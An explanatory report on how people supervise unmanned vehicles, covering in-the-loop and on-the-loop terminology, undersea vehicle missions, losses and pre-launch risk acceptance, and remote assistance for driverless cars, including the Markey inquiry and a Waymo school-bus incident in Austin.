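# Human-in-the-loop and supervisory control of unmanned vehicles: responsibility and override

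## What it means for a person to control or supervise an unmanned vehicle

An unmanned vehicle, such as a pipeline-inspection submersible, a driverless car or a survey drone, moves with no driver, pilot or crew aboard. A person elsewhere usually has some part in what it does, but how much varies greatly. An operator might hold a joystick for the whole trip, or draw a route on a map and then watch the screen for an hour without touching anything. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have terms for these arrangements but do not all use them in the same way, and the differences matter when someone has to determine who could have stopped an accident.

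### Direct control, supervisory control and full autonomy

Much of the vocabulary comes from undersea work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere were controlling underwater machines, especially their arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person operates from a distance. There was interest in sharing the job with a computer because murky water spoiled the camera picture, signals arrived late and noisy, and mechanical arms were clumsier than a diver's hands. No robot could do a one-off job at depth by itself, so it seemed practical to add a modest computer and keep the person for planning and the harder decisions.

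In direct control, or teleoperation, a person at a distance steers the vehicle continuously. In supervisory control, the person sets goals and limits, monitors the vehicle, and intervenes at intervals while the vehicle runs its own control loops, which are cycles of measuring, comparing and correcting. For example, a submersible set to stay at 40 metres reads its depth sensor, uses its thrusters to rise if it has sunk, and reads the sensor again. The operator sets the depth and occasionally checks that it still makes sense, whereas under direct control the operator would watch the depth reading and work the thrusters.

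A mechanical arm that a student at MIT was developing in the same period illustrates both. To teach it to take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut and pressed a button to record the position. The operator then entered commands to grip, turn half a circle and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the thread, and the program repeated the commands. After that, the operator could start the whole job with one button. While it ran, the operator could take over by pulling on the control stick, or halt everything with a stop button.

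In his short essay *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from what happened. Much of this work happens before the vehicle moves. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) add, in a review for the US Army titled *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, that how much the supervisor needs to monitor and intervene depends on how well they planned and gave instructions.

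Full autonomy lies at the far end, where no person takes part in the vehicle's decisions while it runs. People still designed the vehicle, chose its task and sent it out, so the term describes only a period of operation.

A human supervisor can improve the performance of unmanned vehicles even when they could operate without one. In *Paying Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, Cummings and Thornburg describe an experiment in which a network of five unmanned vehicles searched an area and tracked the targets it found. In one condition, the vehicles followed the planning algorithm's plans unchanged. In the other, a person could change the tasks or ask for a new plan more often. With human input, the network found over 20 per cent more targets at each of three workload levels. It also covered more ground, except when replanning came only every 120 seconds, where the difference was not statistically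 significant. Cummings and Thornburg explain that the algorithm was optimising a formula its designers had written in advance, and that occasional human judgment could improve on the result in an uncertain setting. They also warn that an operator who intervenes too much can make such a system perform worse.

### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank's report also introduced a ten-level scale of automation that is still used, ranging from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the person altogether. The usual modern wording comes from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The levels below paraphrase the version that Chen and colleagues reprint. The last column, added here, explains what happens if the person does not respond.

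| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
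| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it "decides" to | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Makes all decisions and ignores the person | The action goes ahead |

"No action" here means only that the computer does not take the step in question. The vehicle may still be unsafe because it can keep moving, as an aircraft does when its pilot lets go of the stick.

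Giving a vehicle a single level of automation, such as "level 5" or "level 7", hides differences between the kinds of work it does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split the work into four functions and graded each one separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. For example, a submersible looking for cracks in a pipe may sweep its sonar along the pipe and mark suspicious echoes without help, so gathering and analysis are highly automated. If an engineer decides which marks deserve a closer look, automation of the decision is low. The vehicle may then steer itself to the chosen spot, so carrying out the decision is highly automated.

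Chen and colleagues link each level to differences in the operator's mental workload, reliance on the machine and understanding of what is happening. They advise designers to choose a level that keeps the operator busy enough to follow events without overwhelming them.

### In the loop and on the loop

The table's last column changes only between levels 5 and 6, and the field's two most common terms mark the same division. In a human-in-the-loop design, a given action cannot happen until a person approves or commands it. In a human-on-the-loop design, the action goes ahead unless a person stops or changes it. The quickest way to tell the two designs apart is to check what happens if the person does nothing.

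Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, turn that test into a causal definition. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch. They object that the ten-level scale treats the step from 5 to 6 as one more increment of machine authority, when the person's role has changed in kind.

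The definition settles how to classify a supervisor who watches, agrees with what the vehicle is about to do and leaves it alone. If the vehicle needed the supervisor's approval to act, the supervisor was in the loop, even if approval was routine. If it did not, the watching made no difference to that action. Baum and Laux still do not call the watching idle, because the supervisor would have responded differently to a bad action. A supervisor on the loop who does step in becomes a necessary cause of the outcome that follows.

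A person can correct a vehicle's behaviour without monitoring it in real time. Baum and Laux distinguish three roles: monitoring in real time, reviewing logs afterwards and adjusting the system for next time, and setting the permitted limits beforehand and revising them with experience. Only the real-time monitor can change a decision as the vehicle makes it.

Cummings and Thornburg use the terms more loosely, treating "human on-the-loop" as the common name for supervisory control, in contrast to the constant direct control of a human in the loop. It is better to keep the two ideas apart, because supervisory control describes how continuously a person steers, while the loop terms describe what a particular action needs from that person. A supervisor who has not touched the controls all day may still be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for the next.

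### A worked example: the survey drone

A hypothetical drone maps a flooded valley and carries a small water sensor to drop into the river. Its flight controller keeps it level by correcting its tilt many times a second, far too fast for a person to do. Its planning software shows the next leg of the route on the operator's map and starts to fly it ten seconds later unless the operator rejects it. The drone releases the sensor only when the operator presses a release key.

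If the operator walks away, the drone stays level, flies its route leg by leg, and returns with the sensor still attached. The operator is out of the loop for balance, on the loop for the route, and in the loop for dropping the sensor. A dead radio link would have the same result, since neither a veto nor an approval could get through. These labels apply to individual functions, so the question of whether the drone has a human in the loop has no single answer.

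Baum and Laux give the example of a car in which a person must confirm each lane change. The car reroutes around traffic unless someone objects, and emergency braking happens too quickly for anyone to correct. But if the person can adjust the brakes' sensitivity in advance, they have some influence over the braking too.

The four functions divide the drone's sensor drop further. The operator decides, but the camera gathered the pictures and the software may have picked out the three spots on the screen. An operator who sees only those three spots is approving a choice the software has already narrowed. Baum and Laux treat whether the person could have reached the same judgment independently, without relying on the system's picture of the world, as a separate question from who has the power of approval, and someone can have full power of approval but little independent basis for using it.

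Whether a person is "in the loop" also depends on which process the loop refers to. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a discussion card made with Dstl, the UK defence ministry's science laboratory, gives the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds a track on the aircraft's radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of air, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and works out how to hit it. There is a human in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but not if it is the guidance after launch. According to the card, a person's involvement can also change during an operation, which makes any fixed label less useful.

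### Situation awareness and override

To know when to use a veto, an operator needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. These are the three levels of Mica Endsley's model, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* calls the most widely adopted. For example, the drone's operator may notice that the battery is at 45 per cent and the wind has risen, understand that the drone is using more power than planned, and predict that it will not get home if it flies two more legs. Each level depends on the one before, so an operator who misses the wind will probably get the rest wrong.

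An override is a human command that takes precedence over what the vehicle is doing or about to do. Rejecting a leg of the route and pulling on the MIT arm's stick in the middle of a job are both overrides. The scale defines levels 7 to 9 by what the computer tells the person after acting. It doesn't specify whether the person can still stop the action, which is often more important for a moving vehicle.

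### What loop language can hide

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to "human in the loop" and all similar phrases. They coined their title on the model of "greenwashing" to describe an organisation that reassures people by mentioning a human in the loop without saying what the human can do. One typical definition they quote requires only human input "at some level", which they call practically meaningless. They also see a legal incentive, because some European data-protection rights apply only to decisions made solely by automated means, so a firm may have reason to mention a human without explaining the human's role.

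Wilson and colleagues mainly target software that makes decisions about people, in fields such as health care and finance, and part of their argument does not apply to vehicles. They accept that a remotely supervised robot has a real loop, in which information comes back from sensors and instructions go out to motors. They say ordinary decision systems have no such return path. Another of their points applies fully to vehicles. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" usually means keeping them informed, without expecting them to act. An operator who has a live video feed but no working commands is in the loop in that sense but does not control the vehicle.

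The paper makes an argument without new measurements of how operators behave, and its proposal to drop the metaphor seems too strong for vehicles. Baum and Laux have shown that the terms can be defined exactly. They also concede the underlying worry that a person who must click "approve" every time, and does so without looking, is in the loop by definition but oversees nothing. Whether someone has meaningful human control, in the philosophers' sense, is a further question. The terms are therefore safe to use only for stating what an action needs from a person.

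According to Wilson and colleagues, a description should also state who is involved, where they are placed, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any real effect. For the invented drone, it might say that one pilot in a van by the river watches a map, a battery reading, and video that arrives half a second late. She has ten seconds to reject each leg of the route, and if she does, the drone hovers in place. The sensor cannot drop until she presses the key, and she cannot call it back once it has dropped.

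## How undersea vehicles are supervised

The drone pilot by the river relies on a radio link for her map, video and veto. Sea water absorbs ordinary radio signals within metres, so an operator must communicate with a submerged vehicle by cable or sound. A cable allows direct control, while sound allows a slow exchange of short messages. Beyond acoustic range, the vehicle follows the instructions its operators loaded before launch.

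### How much sound can carry

Sound travels through sea water at about 1,500 metres a second. An acoustic message to a vehicle 10 km away, for example, takes about 6.7 seconds to arrive, and a question and its answer take 13.3 seconds. An override takes longer, because the person must also notice the problem and decide what to do. The British research vehicle Autosub3 cruises at 1.7 metres a second (Brito and Griffiths, 2009, *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*). It would travel about 23 metres in 13.3 seconds, which rules out steering it with a joystick near an obstacle.

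Sound also carries very little data, and less as the distance grows. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), a survey, describes it as the only wireless option beyond about 100 metres. Frequencies of 1 to 10 kHz can reach tens or even hundreds of kilometres but carry only tens to hundreds of bits a second. Frequencies of 10 to 100 kHz carry kilobits a second over a few kilometres, and higher frequencies reach tens of metres. *Above and Below* (2026) puts the fastest commercial acoustic modems at 62.5 kilobits a second. At that speed, a 100-kilobyte photograph would take 13 seconds to send, compared with more than two hours at 100 bits a second. A 200-bit message with the vehicle's position, depth and battery charge would take two seconds at the slower rate.

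Underwater acoustic links often perform worse in practice. *AquaScope* (2025), a study of sending pictures between mobile phones under water, explains that sound bounces off the surface, the bottom and rocks, so several copies of a signal arrive and interfere with each other. Bubbles and moving water add noise.

Engineers can save capacity by sending a summary of what the sensors found. *Above and Below* tested this for robots that share maps. Its software reduced sonar images to selected points and then to rectangles. Average traffic in three environments ranged from 0.95 to 3.38 kilobits a second, well within a good modem's capacity. An operator could receive a similar outline, but would then depend on what the software selected, as the drone pilot did with her three spots.

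### A mission from plan to retasking

Because operators have so little contact with a vehicle during a dive, they do much of their supervising through the plan they give it beforehand. A plan for an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) lists waypoints, depths or heights above the seabed, and conditions for turning back. Brito and Griffiths describe a plan for Autosub3 to travel 60 km under a glacier at 100 metres above the seabed, and to turn round when it reached its endpoint or had to avoid a collision.

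*Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007) contains a fault log for the same vehicle that includes planning errors. On one mission the vehicle aborted at 50 metres because nobody had specified a depth mode. On another, the operators' override worked, but they used it to end the run early because they mistakenly thought the vehicle was missing its waypoints. They had put a couple of the waypoints in the wrong place.

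Launching and recovering a vehicle from a ship is also risky, and some insurers have wanted owners to share the cost of accidents during these stages. Cautious teams test the vehicle before sending it far. Before Autosub3's first run under the glacier, its team ran a two-hour test, then retrieved and checked the data.

Once the vehicle is under water, the crew on the ship listens for its acoustic status messages and can send a command to stop. The Autosub3 team sent this command when the vehicle failed to home in on its beacon and headed off in an uncontrolled direction. On a later mission, the vehicle went into homing mode by mistake and headed north. The ship had to chase it before the crew could stop it. Fortunately, according to the log, the ship's acoustic equipment allowed a speed of 9 knots instead of the usual 6. The acoustic link can also fail completely, as it did on a 204 km mission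 when the acoustic unit gave no replies and the team had neither tracking nor telemetry.

When the vehicle surfaces, it regains radio contact. It can then fix its position by GPS, send data by satellite and receive a new task, and the operators can compare its actual position with the planned one.

### Cable, ship, satellite and long silence

A tethered vehicle, or remotely operated vehicle (ROV), receives power and commands from its ship through a cable, which also carries live video back. The pilot can therefore steer it continuously and stop it at once. However, the cable limits its range to hundreds of metres or at most a few kilometres, whereas the untethered Autosub3 can travel 400 km.

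A survey vehicle without a cable can go farther while a ship follows it, with people aboard who can track it, recover it and change the plan. The Institute of Marine Research's *Cruise report 2022106*, which covers a Norwegian cruise with a HUGIN survey vehicle, shows how much human effort an "autonomous" survey may need. The team planned 18 missions, five of them while on board, and attempted 11 launches. Three missions collected data and one completed its whole plan. These figures cannot give a general success rate because they come from a single cruise, which also involved equipment testing and bad weather.

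An underwater glider does not need a ship alongside. It changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn that movement into slow forward travel. In October 2025 the manufacturer Teledyne Webb Research launched Redwing, a glider meant to make the first trip round the world by an autonomous underwater vehicle. ScienceBlog reported that Redwing surfaced every 8 to 12 hours to send data by satellite, and that it dived again and kept going if the connection failed. Because it could continue without a connection, the pilot on shore was on the loop.

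When a glider is at the surface, its operator pilots it largely by typing short commands. In a February 2026 log (Rutgers University, 2026), the operator turns on the GPS and tells the glider to hang up and call back in two minutes. In another Rutgers log, from April, the operator loads a mission file and asks for data files.

Large military vehicles go longer without contact, partly by choice, because an antenna above the water or an acoustic reply can reveal their position. In March 2026 the US Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Anduril to demonstrate its Dive-XL (Fletcher 2026, *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel*). They had asked for a vehicle that could work without GPS and stay under water for long periods. The Dive-XL can reportedly travel more than 2,000 nautical miles without surfacing. New Atlas' *US Navy picks robot sub “mothership”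 to unleash underwater drone swarms*, which draws on the manufacturer, gives a more modest demonstrated figure of 100 hours submerged over ten days, less than half of that time.

Australia's navy is buying a related Anduril vehicle, the Ghost Shark. In April 2026 the navy named the unit that will operate it. The unit has a control centre and a deployable team, and according to Naval Today's *Australian Navy names autonomous systems unit* (2026), it can deploy and control its vehicles from any wharf in the world. Later that year the Australian government announced new payloads, including up to 12 sea mines and aerial drones that can circle before attacking (Defense Daily, *Australia Unveils New Anduril Ghost Shark UUV Payloads*).

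The lack of contact is more serious when the vehicle is armed. If a person must approve a weapon's release at the moment it happens, the vehicle has to make contact first and risk discovery. If the person approves the release before departure, the vehicle may act on information that is days old.

### Automatic aborts

Engineers program fault responses for when no operator can help. The usual response is to end the mission and float up. Autosub3 can drop an abort weight to make itself lighter. The abort triggers in its log include going too deep and losing communication between its components. In one case, the vehicle aborted after the abort release could not communicate with the depth controller for 403 seconds.

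Surfacing is a good fallback state in open water because people can find the vehicle even if the mission fails. On 16 January 2026 Redwing's pilot received an abort alert and found that the glider had surfaced and could not dive again. Rutgers University's *Redwing recovery* attributes the damage to a probable encounter with a large marine animal. The glider drifted for four months while students and ocean modellers forecast its path, and a passing research yacht picked it up on 19 May.

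A vehicle stuck on the seabed may still be recoverable. In the Celtic Sea, a faulty navigation sensor sent Autosub3 the wrong way until it hit the bottom and became tangled in a fishing net. The team estimated its position from its emergency beacon, and a ship recovered it a few weeks later, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*.

Abort systems bring risks too. A vehicle that surfaces near the coast may drift among ships. Before one Autosub3 launch, the team found that a distorted part kept them from loading the abort weight properly. If they had missed it, the weight could have dropped out during the mission.

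Under an ice shelf, the floating edge of a continental ice sheet, dropping the weight only presses the vehicle against the ice. Griffiths and Trembanis give a typical ice thickness of 180 metres at the seaward edge. They thought a tethered vehicle might rescue one stranded within a few hundred metres of open water. Farther in, a team that knew the vehicle's exact position might drill down to it with hot water, but at great cost.

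The risk of losing a vehicle to a fault depends partly on where it is operating. A software bug once left an earlier Autosub circling at its working depth in the North Sea, where the crew easily found it by listening for its acoustic pinger. A sample assessment put the chance of losing a vehicle through that bug at 0.001 in open water, 0.1 under sea ice and 0.7 under an ice shelf.

### The loss of Autosub2

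On 16 February 2005, the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton lost Autosub2 on the vehicle's second mission under an ice shelf. It was beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 km inside the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica. According to the centre, the vehicle's beacon gave the team its precise location, but they had no way to retrieve the vehicle.

Fazackerley (2005), in *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'*, reported that the £1.5 million Autosub2 had got into trouble and tried to float to the surface. But the official inquiry, Strutt (2006), *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, had no wreck to examine and judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely causes. The safety response itself may therefore have stranded the vehicle.

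The inquiry also estimated a 52 per cent chance that the underlying fault came from manufacture or assembly, 25 per cent from maintenance, 14 per cent from design, 7 per cent from operations and 1 per cent from external factors. Nobody could inspect the vehicle, but on these estimates the fault most likely arose before the mission began. Strutt accepted that the engineers had followed sound practices, but called their lack of formal risk assessment procedures a major management weakness.

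### Estimating and accepting the risk before launch

The Centre responded with a procedure in which the vehicle's "responsible owner", in this case the Centre's Director, decides in advance what probability of loss to accept, based on the costs of buying, running and replacing the vehicle. The lead scientist lists the missions and their distances, and the technical team estimates the probability of losing the vehicle on them. If the estimate is below the Director's figure, the missions can go ahead. Otherwise the team must reduce the risk or drop missions.

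Too few vehicles had gone under ice shelves for the team to calculate a loss rate. In 2007 Griffiths and Trembanis knew of only two that had tried, and both had disappeared. The Centre instead gave experts, most of them from outside, a list of more than 60 faults from Autosub3's history. It asked them how likely each fault was to lead to loss in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf.

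The experts disagreed widely. For ice shelves, their average answers ranged from about 0.07 to 0.39. Brito and Griffiths built separate models from the optimists' and the pessimists' answers instead of forcing a consensus.

To turn these answers into a risk for a whole journey, they adapted a standard survival estimate, the Kaplan–Meier method:

S(r) = product of (1 − P(eᵢ) / nᵢ) for every fault at a distance up to r

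S(r) is the chance of surviving to distance r, and P(eᵢ) is the experts' probability that fault i would be fatal. In the usual form of the method, nᵢ is the number of records that reach at least the distance at which fault i occurred. For example, if a fault has a 0.5 chance of being fatal and ten records reach that distance, the fault multiplies the chance of survival by 0.95.

In the optimistic model, the probability that the vehicle would survive under an ice shelf fell by about 0.1 over the first 30 km and by 0.02 over the next 70 km. Many faults appeared early, so the team could lower the risk by watching the vehicle for a set distance before sending it under the ice. A vehicle that had completed the first 30 km without loss had about a 98 per cent chance of surviving the next 70 km.

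For a 2009 campaign at Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica, the Director set limits for four possible sets of missions. The first estimates, from the optimistic model to the pessimistic one, exceeded every limit.

| Planned missions | Risk the Director would accept | First estimate of loss | Monitoring distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum set, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum set, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
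| Full set, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Full set, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The monitoring distances in the table would bring the risk within the limits only when combined with changes to the vehicle and to the risk calculation. The engineers redesigned a faulty actuator, excluded the faults from the mission on which it had failed, and assumed that Autosub3 would complete ten 5 km missions without a fault.

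Three runs under the glacier went as planned. On the next, the vehicle's collision avoidance failed and it struck the ice 55 km in. It could not surface there, so it aborted the mission and, though damaged, navigated back to open water the way it came.

The run had also revealed a ridge about 300 metres high on the seabed, and the lead scientist wanted two more missions to study it. Three of the Centre's own experts gave the collision a 0.58 chance of causing a loss. The team added that figure to the model, used a monitoring distance of 48 km, and estimated a 9 per cent risk for the two missions together. The Director authorised the missions, and both succeeded.

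The Director was in the loop for the launch, but nobody could be on the loop once the vehicle was deep under the ice. The procedure gave the decision to a named person with a risk estimate to consider, which the inquiry had found missing. The estimate is hard to check, because two safe returns would be likely whether the risk was 9 or 20 per cent. *Fuzzy System Dynamics Risk Analysis (FuSDRA) of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations* criticises existing methods for concentrating on technical faults and neglecting organisational and human influences.

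Vehicles have continued to disappear under the ice. The University of Gothenburg lost its vehicle Ran on a return expedition to Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica (The Maritime Executive, *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf*). The owner of a research vehicle can reasonably weigh the chance of loss against money and data. The same calculation would not justify sending out a vehicle that might injure a diver or sink a boat, because the Director's limit accounts only for the owner's losses.

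## How driverless road and ground vehicles are supervised

Unlike Autosub3 under the ice, a driverless car in a city can usually reach a person over a wireless network within a fraction of a second, and it can usually stop and wait for a response. The companies that run such cars therefore rely mostly on remote assistance, in which a distant person responds to a car's request for help or suggests a path while the car still drives itself.

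Much of what the public knows about this work comes from letters by seven companies, answering questions that US senator Edward Markey sent them in February 2026. Aurora (2026) runs driverless trucks, while May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox run or develop driverless passenger vehicles. The letters are the companies' own accounts, written to a critic, and they leave out several things he asked for.

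### One request from start to finish

Motional's letter gives the example of a robotaxi that reaches a pickup area with unusual traffic controls. Its software identifies the situation as ambiguous, brings the car to a safe stop and sends a request to Motional's centre in Las Vegas, with details of the scene and a proposed plan. An agent there looks at the feed from the car's outside cameras and sensors, then approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked area. The software checks the surroundings again just before the car moves, and the car stays put if something is in the way. If the agent cannot solve the problem, Motional may send someone to the car.

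At Waymo, each request goes to an available agent who has passed the certification test for that kind of task. Tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo says agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average. The agent then returns to a general pool and may help a different car next, and nobody at Waymo watches a particular car between requests.

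The car does not have to follow an agent's advice. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The car also keeps trying to resolve the problem itself while it waits for an answer, and Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers.

An agent is only an adviser if the car would carry on without an answer. But Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator in a filing that its cars sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they can cross a junction where the traffic lights have lost power. The cars wait for the reply, so the agent is in the loop for that crossing. This waiting held up traffic during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, when requests came in faster than agents could answer them.

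Aurora requires that a truck remain safe even if nobody responds to its request for help. The truck would then, for example, pull off the freeway. Other companies' vehicles also stop or pull over if the connection fails. This can still cause harm, because a stopped car can block an ambulance, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in which an agent gave a driverless car a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and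 an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), the report on his inquiry, cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt them. The assurance may still hold for suggested paths, because a car can compare a path with what its sensors detect and reject one that leads into an obstacle. In Austin, however, the agent supplied a fact that the car had requested, presumably because its software had not determined it, so the car may have had little to check the answer against. The car had stopped correctly before it sent the request, and the agent's answer seems to have made things worse.

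Two other questions in the report are whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain this mistake. The investigators have not yet determined the cause.

### Delay and direct remote driving

Markey asked each company about the delay on its link. The table combines the letters with figures his staff obtained in later correspondence. A millisecond (ms) is a thousandth of a second.

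| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Where they work | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms from car to agent; 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | No, but staff can prompt a short move at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US; 250 ms abroad |
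| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |

These delays matter most in direct control, because the remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago and each command takes time to reach the vehicle. A car at 30 mph travels about 6.7 metres during a total delay of half a second. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and says nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance.

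Markey's office objects that Waymo's overseas link is two-thirds slower than its domestic one. Waymo had already said that network routes matter more than physical distance, and that its American centres have the same delay although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. The overseas link is slower, but the extra tenth of a second is small compared with the seconds an agent spends looking and answering. Even with a perfect link, a car acting on an answer several seconds old needs to check the road again before it moves off.

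Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that said its staff may drive a car remotely while it is in service. Its operators can tell a car to creep forwards or backwards, change its destination or restart its systems. If everything else fails, an operator may steer the car directly. According to Tesla's letter, direct steering can begin only when the car's speed is 2 mph or less, and the car is then limited to 10 mph. The system checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands.

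Tesla allows this because an operator can move a car that has stopped somewhere dangerous sooner than a field worker or the fire service can reach it. The low speed makes delay easier to tolerate, but at 10 mph the car would still travel about 2.2 metres in half a second, enough to hit someone standing close by. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its delay is or how often operators drive.

Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the traffic lane. Waymo does not count this as remote driving and wrote in February 2026 that agents had used it only in training. Unlike Tesla's method, it involves no continuous steering by a person, but in both cases a remote person makes the car move.

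California's new rules require remote drivers to hold a dedicated permit, while remote assistants need only a valid driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The rules count someone as a remote driver if they perform the "dynamic driving task", meaning the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking and watching the road.

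### A person behind the wheel

A safety driver sits in the vehicle and can brake or steer immediately, without relying on a communications link. The driver has to watch the road the whole time, whereas a remote assistant can wait for a request. Companies often use safety drivers when they start testing driverless software. This is expensive because each vehicle needs its own driver. The driver may also stop paying attention, as happened before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

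Some paid services also keep a driver. In a filing to the California regulator, Tesla (2026) says its rides in the state use Level 2 driver assistance. On the scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, a Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly and decide when to switch it on or off. Tesla's Austin service, by contrast, uses an automated system supported by remote operators.

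A passenger could easily confuse these services. In its filing, Waymo asked the regulator to stop companies from calling a Level 2 service "driverless", "self-driving" or a "robotaxi". Tesla replied that existing laws against misleading advertising were enough. The distinction is useful, although Waymo has a commercial interest in it, because the human has a different job in each case. The driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for noticing danger, whereas a remote assistance agent learns of a problem only after the software detects it.

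### Seventy agents and three thousand cars

Waymo told Markey that, as of February 2026, it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. About half of its agents worked in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo's recall of nearly 3,900 cars in June shows that the fleet has since grown.

The ratio is about 43 cars per agent. Agents respond to requests from the whole fleet, and some cars are parked or charging, so the ratio does not mean that each agent watches 43 cars. It also does not measure how much help the cars need.

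Waymo's published staffing is compatible with cars that ask for help anywhere from hardly ever to several times a trip. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo reported about 400,000 paid trips a week, or roughly 34 for every agent-hour. If each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time, the agents could answer at most about 3.5 requests per trip.

Waymo assigns more complex emergencies to a US-based Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car struck a student at low speed in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The agent had no part in the braking, which happened too quickly for anyone to help remotely.

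Agents in the Philippines must hold a local driving licence, pass an English test and learn the road rules of the places where the cars drive. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one. An American licence does show that its holder has passed a test on the relevant rules. But an agent in the United States made the Austin error, so location alone is a poor guide to competence.

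The letters describe considerable training. Waymo certifies agents for each type of request, retests them every six months and removes them from live work if they make a mistake. Motional's programme takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. Waymo also commissioned an audit by the testing company TÜV SÜD, which found in 2025 that Waymo's practices matched a guide to remote assistance written by an industry consortium. The audit therefore measures consistency with the industry's own guide more than how often agents get things right.

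Working hours for similar jobs differ considerably between companies. Aurora's agents work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's agents work shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. No company supplied error rates that would show whether the longer shifts cause more mistakes.

### The number nobody would give

All seven companies declined to disclose how often their vehicles receive remote help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would let competitors see its engineering progress, and argued that the raw count is unimportant because its cars resolve most requests by themselves. May Mobility wrote that companies measure assistance differently, so the numbers would not be comparable and might mislead people.

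More broadly, the companies argue that assistance is a safeguard. Waymo's cars may request more context even when they could confidently proceed, so a high number of requests might reflect caution. Human answers can also help engineers improve the software. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. The drop is encouraging, but these figures are shares of a total that could have risen or fallen in the meantime.

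Waymo also claims that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. This figure is more relevant to safety than any count of requests, but it measures the cars and the agents together, so it does not show how the cars would perform with fewer people helping them.

Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the claim that these cars are autonomous. It also cites cars pulling over when they lose contact with an agent as evidence of dependence. The companies reply that a car able to reach a safe stop does not depend on an agent for safety. The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of dependence, since a car may need a person to finish its trip but not to avoid a crash. A city full of stopped cars would still be a public problem.

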